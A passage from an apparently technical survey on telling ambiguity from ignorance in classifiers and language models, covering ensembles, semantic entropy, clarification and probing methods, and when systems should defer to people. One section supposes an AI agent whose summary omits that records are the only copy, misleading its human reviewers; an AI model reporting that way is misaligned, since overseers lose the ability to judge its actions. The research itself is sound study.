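Many outcomes happen only once. Any number of doctors can say whether a patient needs a cast, but the patient either gets one or doesn't, and nobody can observe the same bone healing both ways. Ahdritz and colleagues say that this limitation is inherent to the task. Repeated labels are easiest to get from crowds of labellers, or from a large model that is teaching a smaller one. (Sampling a language model twice doesn't produce a pair of this kind, since both answers come from the model and not from the people it imitates.)

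Repeated labels, where they exist, show what labellers think, which may be wrong. If every doctor learned the same wrong rule for a certain fracture, they would all agree, and a model that had also learned the rule would show no uncertainty.

The labels must also be independent. If all the scans are ambiguous but the second doctor sees the first one's label and copies it 40 percent of the time, the two will agree on 70 percent of scans, and the estimated epistemic variance will be 0.1 instead of zero. If all the scans are clear-cut, by contrast, but each doctor is careless and independently misreads one in ten, the pairs of labels will look like two tosses of a coin from the drawer, and the estimate will fall from 0.25 to 0.16.

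*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models some of this dependence by letting groups of similar experts share a source of noise. Its algorithm recovered the groups in tests on synthetic data.

The guarantees also hold only on average over cases the model treats alike. If half the scans in a group are ambiguous and half are clear-cut, every scan gets an aleatoric score of 0.5 bits, which is wrong for each one. The epistemic score is also 0.5 bits, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 bits would send all of them to a doctor, even though the doctor's opinion would be no better than a coin flip for half of them.

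The averages also apply only to cases from the same source as the repeated labels. If the hospital buys a new kind of scanner, the guarantee no longer holds until someone collects new labels. This is a serious gap for safety because people most want a system to ask for help with unfamiliar cases.

### A prior in place of a second label

A Bayesian can reply that the learner is meant to combine single labels with a prior, which can contain information the data lack. Someone who knows that doctors rarely disagree about casts will conclude, without needing a second label, that a 50 percent forecast reflects the model's ignorance. Bengs and colleagues themselves conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, and that the prior will then influence how much of it the learner reports.

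If each X-ray has only one label, what the learner concludes depends entirely on its prior. Suppose it starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the scans are ambiguous rather than clear-cut. Each label is equally likely either way, so after a million labels the odds are still 3 to 1. Pairs of labels for the same scan would change the odds quickly. Each pair that agrees doubles the odds that the scans are clear-cut, so after ten such pairs the odds would be about 341 to 1 in favour of clear-cut scans.

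The reply is sound when there is good evidence for the prior, as when the learner has counted the coins in the drawer. It can also hold when the prior links cases to each other. Bengs and colleagues note that learners usually assume similar inputs have similar chances, so neighbouring cases serve as repeated tosses of one coin. If a thousand nearly identical scans have mixed labels, a learner that assumes this will classify such scans as ambiguous. It will be wrong if doctors are responding to a hairline crack that the learner's measure of similarity doesn't capture.

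More data will correct a Bayesian learner's mistakes if the truth is among the models it considers and it can do the calculations. Ahdritz and colleagues object that the first condition is often difficult or impossible to test in practice. Johnson and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't met. They gave several methods plenty of data from a curve that varies rapidly in some places and slowly in others. A Bayesian method that assumed the wrong degree of smoothness became confident and wrong where the curve varied rapidly, and so did an ensemble. The pair-prediction model also failed to fit that part of the curve, but its uncertainty matched its error.

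Priors and repeated labels can be combined. A hospital that can't afford two labels for every scan could use a Bayesian model or an ensemble on all of them, and check the model's epistemic scores against a few hundred scans that two doctors have read. Ahdritz and colleagues propose higher-order calibration as a test for such models.

### Two reviewers for the same action

The same counts apply to people who review an AI agent's actions. Suppose an agent predicts a 50 percent chance that a reviewer will approve a certain kind of action, such as deleting old customer records. If each action gets only one verdict, the company can't tell whether the reviewers know something the agent doesn't or are deciding more or less at random.

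It can find out by having two people judge a sample of the actions separately. If the agent's average forecast is $\bar p$ and the reviewers disagree at rate $D$, the epistemic part of the variance is

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)-\frac{D}{2}.$$

If the reviewers disagree on 20 of 200 actions, 0.20 of the agent's 0.25 uncertainty is about something the reviewers know, so asking them is useful and the agent could learn from their answers. If they disagree on 90 of the 200, that part is only 0.025. A single reviewer's verdict is then close to a coin flip, and the company would do better to write a clearer rule or find better-informed reviewers than to collect more verdicts of the same kind.

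The calculation's reliability depends on the reviewers' independence. It is easy to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, but harder to stop both from relying on the same faulty information, particularly if it comes from the agent. If the agent's summary omits that the records are the only copy, both reviewers may approve the deletion, and their agreement would look like knowledge. At least one of them should therefore inspect the records directly, without reading the agent's summary first.

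Replacing the second reviewer with an AI model would save money, but a copy of the agent would probably make the same mistakes as the agent. Even two careful people may both miss a kind of harm that nobody has seen before. An agent that had learned to predict their approval perfectly would have zero epistemic variance for an action that would cause such harm, and a trigger based on that variance would let the action go ahead.

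## Whether ensembles and Bayesian networks separate the two in practice

Few hospitals or companies can get independent second labels for every case, so engineers usually train on single labels. They then approximate a second-order distribution over the network's predictions and use it to compute separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. Several teams have tested these scores on standard image datasets and disagree about how badly the separation fails.

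### How the methods produce a spread of predictions

A deep ensemble usually has five to ten members, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation get their varied predictions from a single network. The Laplace approximation sets the width of its bell curve by how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so the curve is wide where the loss hardly changes.

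An evidential network outputs the second-order distribution directly. For each label, it gives a number that works like a count of past observations. Counts of 8 for heads and 2 for tails represent the belief a Bayesian with a uniform prior would hold after seeing 8 heads and 2 tails, and counts of zero represent the uniform prior. The training data doesn't include these counts, so the network has to learn them from single labels.

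Most studies then apply the entropy decomposition. Its main rival, "Gaussian logits", applies Kendall and Gal's variance split to logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. To turn either part of the variance into an entropy, the method draws random logits with that variance around the average logit, converts them to probabilities, averages those probabilities, and computes the entropy of the result.

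That last step causes a problem when two labels have the same average logit. The averaged probability is then 50 percent whatever the variance, so both scores are 1 bit. A fair coin would get the highest possible epistemic score even if the network had learned that it was fair.

### The benchmark that opened the dispute

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested all of them on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet. For the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, they measured the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric scores from the entropy decomposition. A correlation of 1 means the two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve were at least 0.93.

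Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' epistemic estimates and human labellers' disagreement about each image. It was at most 0.45, and they attributed the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the decomposition formulas.

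They also found two scores with a correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric score is the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The epistemic score, called the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's internal features in the network are from those of the training images in the nearest class. It was unrelated to human disagreement, and it beat every other method at detecting photographs that the team had digitally degraded. But it was the only method trained to detect such photographs, and its training used the same level of degradation as the test. Two kinds of ensemble did better than it at the next level up.

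### Why correlated scores need not mean failure

De Jong and colleagues reply that if the noisy parts of a data set are also the parts that a model knows least about, two perfect scores would rise and fall together. They also prove that a score can follow both kinds of uncertainty without separating them. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and suppose they vary independently and by the same amount. Then the correlation between their total and the epistemic part is

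$$\rho(U_a+U_e,\,U_e)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U_e)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(U_a+U_e)\,\mathrm{Var}(U_e)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71.$$

Total uncertainty correlates as strongly with its aleatoric part as with its epistemic part. If researchers check only that each score correlates with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, they could pass a system that reports the total for both scores. De Jong and colleagues therefore also require each score to be uncorrelated with the other kind whenever the two kinds vary independently.

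Nobody can observe the true amounts of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the team tries to change one at a time. In one experiment, they retrain the models on 1 to 100 percent of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they shuffle 0 to 100 percent of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. In both, they correlate the average uncertainty score with the model's error rate, which they use as a proxy for the added uncertainty.

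They average the gaps between the four correlations and their ideal values into one error figure, where zero is perfect. A system that reported total uncertainty as both scores would get 0.5 if the total followed the error rate exactly. Across four data sets, the entropy decomposition's error averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the type of network. The error for Gaussian logits averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, which is no better than reporting the total twice. The Gaussian logits method's epistemic score rose steeply with label noise, as expected from a method that gives both scores 1 bit when two labels look equally likely.

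The most encouraging result comes from applying the entropy decomposition to an ensemble of three networks that the team trained from scratch on ImageNet. The table gives the size of each correlation with the error rate.

| | Changing the amount of data | Changing the label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic score | 0.974 (ideal 1) | 0.015 (ideal 0) |
| Aleatoric score | 0.947 (ideal 0) | 0.999 (ideal 1) |

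The epistemic score passes both tests. The aleatoric score tracks noise almost perfectly, but it tracks the amount of data almost as closely. A rule that defers based on the epistemic score alone might therefore work, but one that uses the aleatoric score to decide when not to defer would not. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure comes from a single run with four settings.

### How far the two papers conflict

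Perfect scores would correlate exactly as strongly as the true uncertainties do. The reply therefore works for the ImageNet scores only if the true correlation is around 0.78 or higher, well above the benchmark's estimate of 0.45.

But that estimate is less reliable than it looks, because human disagreement is a rough measure. Even when Mucsányi and colleagues picked each method's best score for predicting disagreement, nearly all the correlations fell between 0.37 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore about as high as any score gets, and the true link between the two kinds of uncertainty could be much stronger.

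Their better evidence comes from testing each score on the task meant for the other. The epistemic scores predicted labeller disagreement well, and the aleatoric scores were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting degraded photographs. A correlation between the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties doesn't easily explain that second result. However, blurring a photograph destroys information as well as making it unfamiliar, so some of the rise in the aleatoric score may be legitimate.

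De Jong and colleagues test averages over a whole data set, while a deferring system has to decide about each image separately. The average epistemic score can be unaffected by label noise even if the epistemic and aleatoric scores rank individual images in nearly the same order. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test doesn't guarantee separation for individual cases. Both their result and the benchmark's can be true, but the benchmark's is more relevant to deciding when to defer.

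Pretraining accounts for some of the gap. The benchmark's ImageNet models started from a network already trained on the same collection. When de Jong and colleagues adapted three copies of one pretrained network to CIFAR-10, the epistemic scores became very small, and each score had a correlation above 0.9 with the other kind of uncertainty. The error figure was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for the ensemble trained from scratch. This is a problem in practice because engineers often start from a pretrained model. But pretraining can't explain the benchmark's high correlations on CIFAR-10, where the models were trained from scratch.

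The teams found that the aleatoric score changed in opposite directions as the training set grew. It rose in de Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble but fell in the benchmark's ensemble, from 0.235 with a tenth of the data to 0.084 with all of it. Training time is a likely reason for the difference. De Jong and colleagues gave small training sets proportionally more passes, and they show on a toy problem that without the extra passes, a model fits a small set poorly and its epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric. If training time is the reason, an engineer can shift uncertainty from one score to the other by stopping training earlier.

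### Objects the network has never seen

Kendall and Gal expected epistemic uncertainty to reveal inputs unlike the training data, as did Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Of the methods Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared, ensembles separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty best, but the two scores still interacted. This surprised them, because only epistemic uncertainty should depend on the model.

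De Jong and colleagues tested this directly by leaving one class out of the training data and measuring how well the epistemic and aleatoric scores each picked out images of that class, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For ensembles on CIFAR-10 with the entropy decomposition, the epistemic score reached only 0.701, barely above the aleatoric score's 0.689.

They suspect that the network represents unfamiliar images with the same internal features as familiar ones. A network trained without pictures of trucks may represent a truck as something between a car and a ship. Every member of an ensemble might then split its probability between those two labels, and since the members agree, the formula counts the uncertainty as noise. An unfamiliar but clearly visible object was the textbook case for asking a person, yet here the epistemic score is hardly better than the aleatoric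 one at detecting it.

### Evidential networks

In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the method appeared to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on a toy curve with extra noise in the middle of the training range. Later work has been much less favourable. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that training may not settle on a single second-order distribution. This fits the earlier proof that no loss on single outcomes rewards a model for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They conclude that the epistemic scores are relative, so a score may show that one input is more uncertain than another, but its size has no fixed meaning.

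Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the epistemic score doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. They think these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which can be useful despite their poor uncertainty estimates.

In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the penalty that pulls the evidential network towards a uniform belief had a maximum weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, but this had to be cut to 0.001 on ImageNet because the network couldn't learn otherwise. The scale of the uncertainty scores can therefore be so arbitrary that a threshold chosen on one dataset wouldn't work on the other. On CIFAR-10, the network's aleatoric and epistemic scores also had a correlation of 0.9993, so they gave almost the same information.

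### Larger networks disagree less

A threshold on ensemble disagreement has a further problem, which gets worse as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks would give an event a 90 percent chance and the other half 10 percent. If each member of a large ensemble averages several of these networks, chosen at random, the members will disagree less than single networks would.

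| Networks averaged into each member | Epistemic score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.126 |
| 16 | 0.029 |

Nobody has learned anything about the event, and the total stays at 1 bit, but the formula now classifies some of the epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. Averaging in pairs is enough to bring the epistemic score below the earlier threshold of 0.3 bits. The disagreement still exists inside each member, but the formula only measures disagreement between members.

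Kirsch confirmed the effect by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank and gradually became less useful for identifying photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar.

Kirsch's more speculative idea is that one large network behaves like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. In ensembles of increasingly wide networks trained on handwritten digits, the members disagreed less, including on unfamiliar pictures, while accuracy stayed about the same. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) had already described this pattern in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and their disagreement came close to that of a full ensemble. This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, and his results with large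 pretrained vision models were mixed.

Lower scores don't always mean a worse ranking. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from clothing, although Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked decline for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The clearest danger is that a company upgrades to a larger model but keeps the threshold it set for the old one. The system would then send fewer questions to people, and the company might take this as a sign that the new model has learned more. Ensembles of language models may pose the same risk.

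### Training one score on human disagreement

The entropy decomposition derives both scores from the same predictions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) computes them in separate parts of the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can interpret, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the overall rating. In this version, five small modules predict each concept, and their lowest and highest answers form a credal set. The variance between the modules' answers is the epistemic score. Another module, trained on how often human annotators disagreed or answered "unknown", produces the aleatoric score.

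On restaurant reviews, the new model's aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. Removing the extra module lowered the new model's correlation to 0.356 as well, but left its epistemic score almost unchanged. Most of the improvement probably comes from the annotators' labels, which the rival methods never trained on. When the module was trained without those labels, the best correlation was 0.523. This agrees with the work on repeated labels, where a second opinion supplied information that single labels lack.

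The method has limits. For emotions in online comments, the correlation with disagreement was below 0.2. On restaurant reviews, the epistemic score's correlation with the model's errors was only about 0.3, though still higher than the competing methods'. Errors are also an imperfect check on an epistemic score, because chance causes some of them. And separate modules don't guarantee separate scores. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) acknowledges, for a similar design, that the outputs can still be correlated if their prediction targets are.

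Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend nearly the opposite of the deferral proposal. They would send reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty to a person and collect more training data for those with high epistemic uncertainty. In their test, the model was right on 85.7 percent of the reviews marked for a person and only 56.6 percent of those marked for data collection. People would therefore spend their time on the group where the model did best, while the group with the most mistakes waited for the next round of training.

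Their reason is that an ambiguous review calls for human judgement. When they replaced the model's least certain concepts with the annotators' answers, accuracy rose by 18.7 points if they chose the concepts by aleatoric score and by 6.4 points if they chose by epistemic score. So human input can help most where the uncertainty is scored as aleatoric. But those answers came from the answer key, and a person reading the same vague review might well answer "unknown".

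### What an escalation rule would get wrong

De Jong and colleagues report that, with current methods, both the epistemic and aleatoric scores tend to rise when something blocks the object from view, as in the earlier picture. A rule that defers whenever the epistemic score is high would then call in a person to no benefit.

An engineer might try to prevent this by having the system ask only when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric score is low. Suppose it asks about images in the top fifth by epistemic score and the bottom half by aleatoric score. If the two scores were unrelated, it would ask about 10 percent of images. If they follow a joint bell curve, the share is about 5 percent at a rank correlation of 0.45, about 1 percent at 0.78, and practically zero at 0.99. The system would then rarely ask, more because of the formula than because of what the model has learned.

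Without the aleatoric condition, the system would ask questions again, but at such correlations it would ask about much the same images as a system that used total uncertainty. It might as well use the total, which takes less computation. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a single ordinary network predicted its own mistakes about as well as most of the elaborate methods did. On ImageNet, this ability held up even when the photographs were so heavily corrupted that accuracy fell below 25 percent, though on CIFAR-10 it declined along with accuracy.

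Total uncertainty can therefore be a fair guide to when a classifier is likely to be wrong. But neither total uncertainty nor the aleatoric score shows whether a person would do better, since the person may have information the model lacks.

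## Whether sampling a language model separates ambiguity from ignorance

The ensembles in the previous section gave engineers several models to compare. A company that deploys a language model usually has only one set of trained weights, so $M=1$ and the averaged prediction is just that model's prediction, $p_1$. The entropy decomposition then gives

$$I=H(\bar p)-H(p_1)=H(p_1)-H(p_1)=0.$$

The formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever the question, and a system that waited for epistemic uncertainty would never defer.

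A language model writes by randomly picking one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, according to probabilities it computes. Asking it the same question ten times can therefore produce several different answers. All ten answers come from the same distribution, even though they look somewhat like the votes of an ensemble. They can be used to make a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer, but not to tell whether those probabilities reflect chance or ignorance.

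Training several large language models is too expensive for most companies, and cheaper substitutes can fail to separate ambiguity from ignorance. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, put five different sets of worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and treated the five resulting predictions as an ensemble. The aleatoric score, which should be higher for ambiguous questions, averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear ones. Researchers have tried many other ways to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using one model.

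### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question ten times and group answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model, or a smaller tool built for the purpose, judges whether two answers imply each other. The score is the entropy of the groups. In the simpler version, each group's probability is its share of the ten answers.

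Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, the correct answer, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at ranking wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691.

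The method can group answers wrongly. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although either would have answered the question of when a television service launched. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) found that taking the question into account when comparing answers raised its own estimator's average score from 0.742 to 0.759.

Perfect grouping still wouldn't show why the answers vary. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, with these results:

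| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest number on the FM dial? | "87.5" six times, "76" four times | 0.971 bits | Asking which country the user means |
| What does sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" six times, "KRAS G12D" four times | 0.971 bits | Looking up the drug |

The FM band starts at 87.5 megahertz in Europe and 76 in Japan, so the model's answers may vary only because the question doesn't specify a region. Its answers about sotorasib are close to guesses. Semantic entropy is the same for both questions because it measures total uncertainty. A trigger based on it would fire for both or for neither, and wouldn't indicate whether the system should ask the user or search a database.

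### When several answers are right

Semantic entropy detects ignorance well in tests, which is a little surprising if it measures only total uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the test questions, nearly all of which have a single right answer.

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and $p^*$ the true distribution. The model's expected log loss splits into

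$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees ignorance. The model in the table gives neither answer about sotorasib a probability above 60 percent, so whichever is right, its epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log_2 0.6=0.737$ bits.

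The guarantee is weaker in the other direction, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues use the model's average loss to bound how often this happens. Suppose the average loss is 0.4 bits and the model assigns its top answer a probability of at least 95 percent in four cases out of five. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 5 percent, so the loss is at least $-\log_2 0.05=4.32$ bits. At most $0.4/(4.32\times0.8)$, or about 12 percent, of the confident answers can therefore be wrong.

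Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. If 60 percent of people who ask about the FM dial are in Europe and 40 percent are in Japan, the model's distribution of answers matches the true distribution exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero even though its entropy is as high as before.

A short proof shows that no formula computed from the prediction alone can fix this. Take any prediction $p$ over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only right answer is the one to which $p$ assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most $1/K$, so epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$. Any score computed from $p$ is the same in both cases.

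Using several models doesn't solve the problem under this definition. Suppose three models are asked to name one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), and each is certain of a different one. Their mutual information is as high as it can be, but if the three answers are equally likely in the true distribution, the models' average prediction matches it exactly.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, which is based on real Google searches, and counted how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia together with the question's keywords. Another model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67 and 33 percent.

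They then checked how well each score ranked questions by true epistemic uncertainty. The ranges below cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ensemble combined three different language models.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

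The scores got worse as ambiguity increased, and for the most ambiguous questions many methods tended to rank the questions in the wrong order.

Part of this collapse may come from how the test defines ignorance. A model that names Elsa 99 percent of the time and Anna 1 percent of the time always answers correctly. But because it doesn't match Wikipedia's proportions, its epistemic uncertainty is 1.29 bits, well above the 0.737 bits of a model that gives the right answer about sotorasib only 60 percent of the time. Anyone deciding whether to call for help would want the opposite order. Tomov and colleagues note that nobody has shown that language models approach such proportions with unlimited data, although other ways of counting gave similar distributions. The proof that entropy can't identify ignorance doesn't depend on Wikipedia, so it holds even if the true collapse is smaller than the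 test found.

### Asking clearer versions of the question

The proof covers scores computed from one prediction, but changing the question lets the system compare more than one prediction, even with a single model.

In Hou and colleagues' method, a language model first writes several clarifications of the user's question, such as "in Europe" or "in Japan". The system answers each clarified question separately, usually several times, and then compares the results. If $C$ is the clarification, $Y$ the answer and $p_C$ the distribution of answers to the clarified question, the average prediction $\bar p$ has an entropy of

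$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(p_C)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

In the usual entropy decomposition, disagreement between models suggests ignorance. This method uses clarified versions of the question in place of models and swaps the two labels, so disagreement between the answers suggests that the question was ambiguous.

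The method separates the two questions in the earlier table. If six of ten clarifications specify Europe and four specify Japan, and the model always gives the same answer to a given version, all 0.971 bits count as aleatoric. Rewording the sotorasib question gives the model no new information, so its answers to each version still split six to four, and all 0.971 bits count as epistemic.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric score could identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer them. The aleatoric score reached 0.717 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, and 0.813 on a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, compared with 0.660. When they used clarifications from the datasets' own annotations, its results rose to 0.898 and 0.967.

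Writing good clarifications is therefore the hard part, and it takes knowledge. AmbigQA notes that many of the ambiguities in its questions become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. A model that doesn't know that FM bands differ between countries is unlikely to suggest "in Japan". The method would then count the variation in the model's answers as epistemic, and the system might search for a fact when it should have asked the user.

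The method also assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of randomness. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that an outcome can be random even if the question is clear. Clarifying the question doesn't help predict the flip of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, so Hou and colleagues' formula classifies all 0.971 bits of uncertainty as epistemic, even if the model gives heads a probability of exactly 60 percent.

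Vashurin and colleagues split the total in three instead. Let $\theta$ stand for the choice of model, $p_{C,\theta}$ for that model's answers after clarification, and $I_\theta(Y;C)$ for how much the clarification tells that model about the answer. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C,\theta}\big[H(p_{C,\theta})\big]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[I_\theta(Y;C)\big]}_{\text{specification}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

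A system can reduce specification uncertainty by asking the user what they mean, and its designers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by improving the model. Vashurin and colleagues say the only way to avoid the risk from the residual uncertainty is to abstain. Because the system has a separate score for deciding when to ask, it doesn't need to classify an ambiguous question, like the one about the capital of Georgia, as aleatoric or epistemic.

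On 1,000 pairs of intact and deliberately damaged questions, the specification score achieved 0.77 to 0.79 at identifying the damaged ones across three sets of models, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the standard aleatoric score. The advantage was clearer on AmbigQA, where the specification score reached 0.60 to 0.67 and the standard aleatoric score about 0.5. Residual aleatoric uncertainty was the most useful of the three for detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question, which is a problem for a rule that bases deference only on the epistemic term.

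With a single model, the epistemic term is again zero.

| Question | Specification (bits) | Residual (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number on the FM dial | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |
| What sotorasib targets | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |
| How the 60 percent coin will land | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |

One model and some good clarifications are enough to decide when to ask users what they mean, but not to tell whether the model lacks a fact or the outcome is random.

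### Putting an answer in the prompt

In 2024, Yadkori and co-authors proposed iterative prompting as a way to separate ambiguity from ignorance. The system samples an answer, adds it to the prompt and repeats the question. The earlier answer shouldn't change the model's probabilities if they already match the true odds, but it might act as evidence and change them if they don't. The epistemic score is the mutual information between successive answers, which measures the size of this change.

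If the model always repeats whatever answer about sotorasib appears in the prompt, the mutual information is 0.971 bits. If its predictions for the coin don't depend on previous results, the mutual information is zero. This method resembles pair prediction, except that both answers come from the model.

The method works only if models ignore misleading text when they have learned the answer and follow it when they haven't. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, citing research on how models handle text that conflicts with what they have learned. In their tests, iterative prompting scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA, much like semantic entropy. Ambiguous questions may pose a further problem. If "76" appears in the prompt, the model could reasonably infer that the user is in Japan and change its answer, which would look like ignorance.

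Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried a similar test on single tokens. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they built a prompt containing the original text, that token, a document separator, and the original text again. If any of these prompts made the model much more certain, they took its uncertainty to be epistemic.

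They first showed that a language model can learn to behave this way. They trained one on artificial questions, half with fixed answers and half with answers that changed at random each time, and marked each question with its type. When a question had a fixed answer, the model copied the answer in its prompt, even when that answer was wrong. When the answer was random, the model kept its original probabilities for the possible answers.

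The results were weaker on ordinary text, which has no such marks. With LLaMA models, the test scored between 0.61 and 0.71 at identifying tokens that a larger model could predict confidently, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy. Without the marker between documents, the score fell to 0.56 in one comparison. With Pythia, another family of models, the test scored about 0.54, no better than entropy alone. A company would have to test the method on each model it used.

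### Reading the model's internal states

Ahdritz and colleagues had much more success with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In their example, the text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may spread its probability over many continuations of either text, but a larger one probably does so only for the second.

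When a small model was uncertain about a token, they ran the same text through a large one. If the large model was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Otherwise, they labelled it "aleatoric-like". They trained the probe to predict this label from the small model's activations alone. To stop it from relying on the small model's entropy, they trained separate probes for narrow entropy ranges, such as 2 to 3 bits.

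A probe on LLaMA 7B's activations scored 0.93 at predicting when LLaMA 65B would be certain, while the small model's output entropy scored 0.54. The probe was trained on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training ended, but it still scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site. Probes on Pythia transferred less well, scoring 0.67 on code. The small model's activations evidently contain information about its ignorance that its output probabilities don't show.

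These scores exclude borderline cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included tokens that the large model was moderately certain about, accuracy in the LLaMA 65B comparison fell from the high 80s to about 75 percent.

Tomov and colleagues also trained probes to predict epistemic uncertainty about a whole answer before the model began to write it. Their better type of probe scored 0.69 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.56 to 0.64 on MAQA. This suggests that a good result on single tokens may not carry over to whole answers. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because these probes had a different target, the model's distance from Wikipedia's proportions.

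For deference, the choice of label matters more than the probe's accuracy. When the probe labels uncertainty epistemic, it predicts that a larger model could answer the question, so the obvious response is to consult that model rather than a person. When the larger model can't answer either, the label is "aleatoric-like". A question about a customer's unpublished contract would get that label, so the system wouldn't refer it to the customer, who could answer it immediately.

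### Measuring uncertainty in one pass

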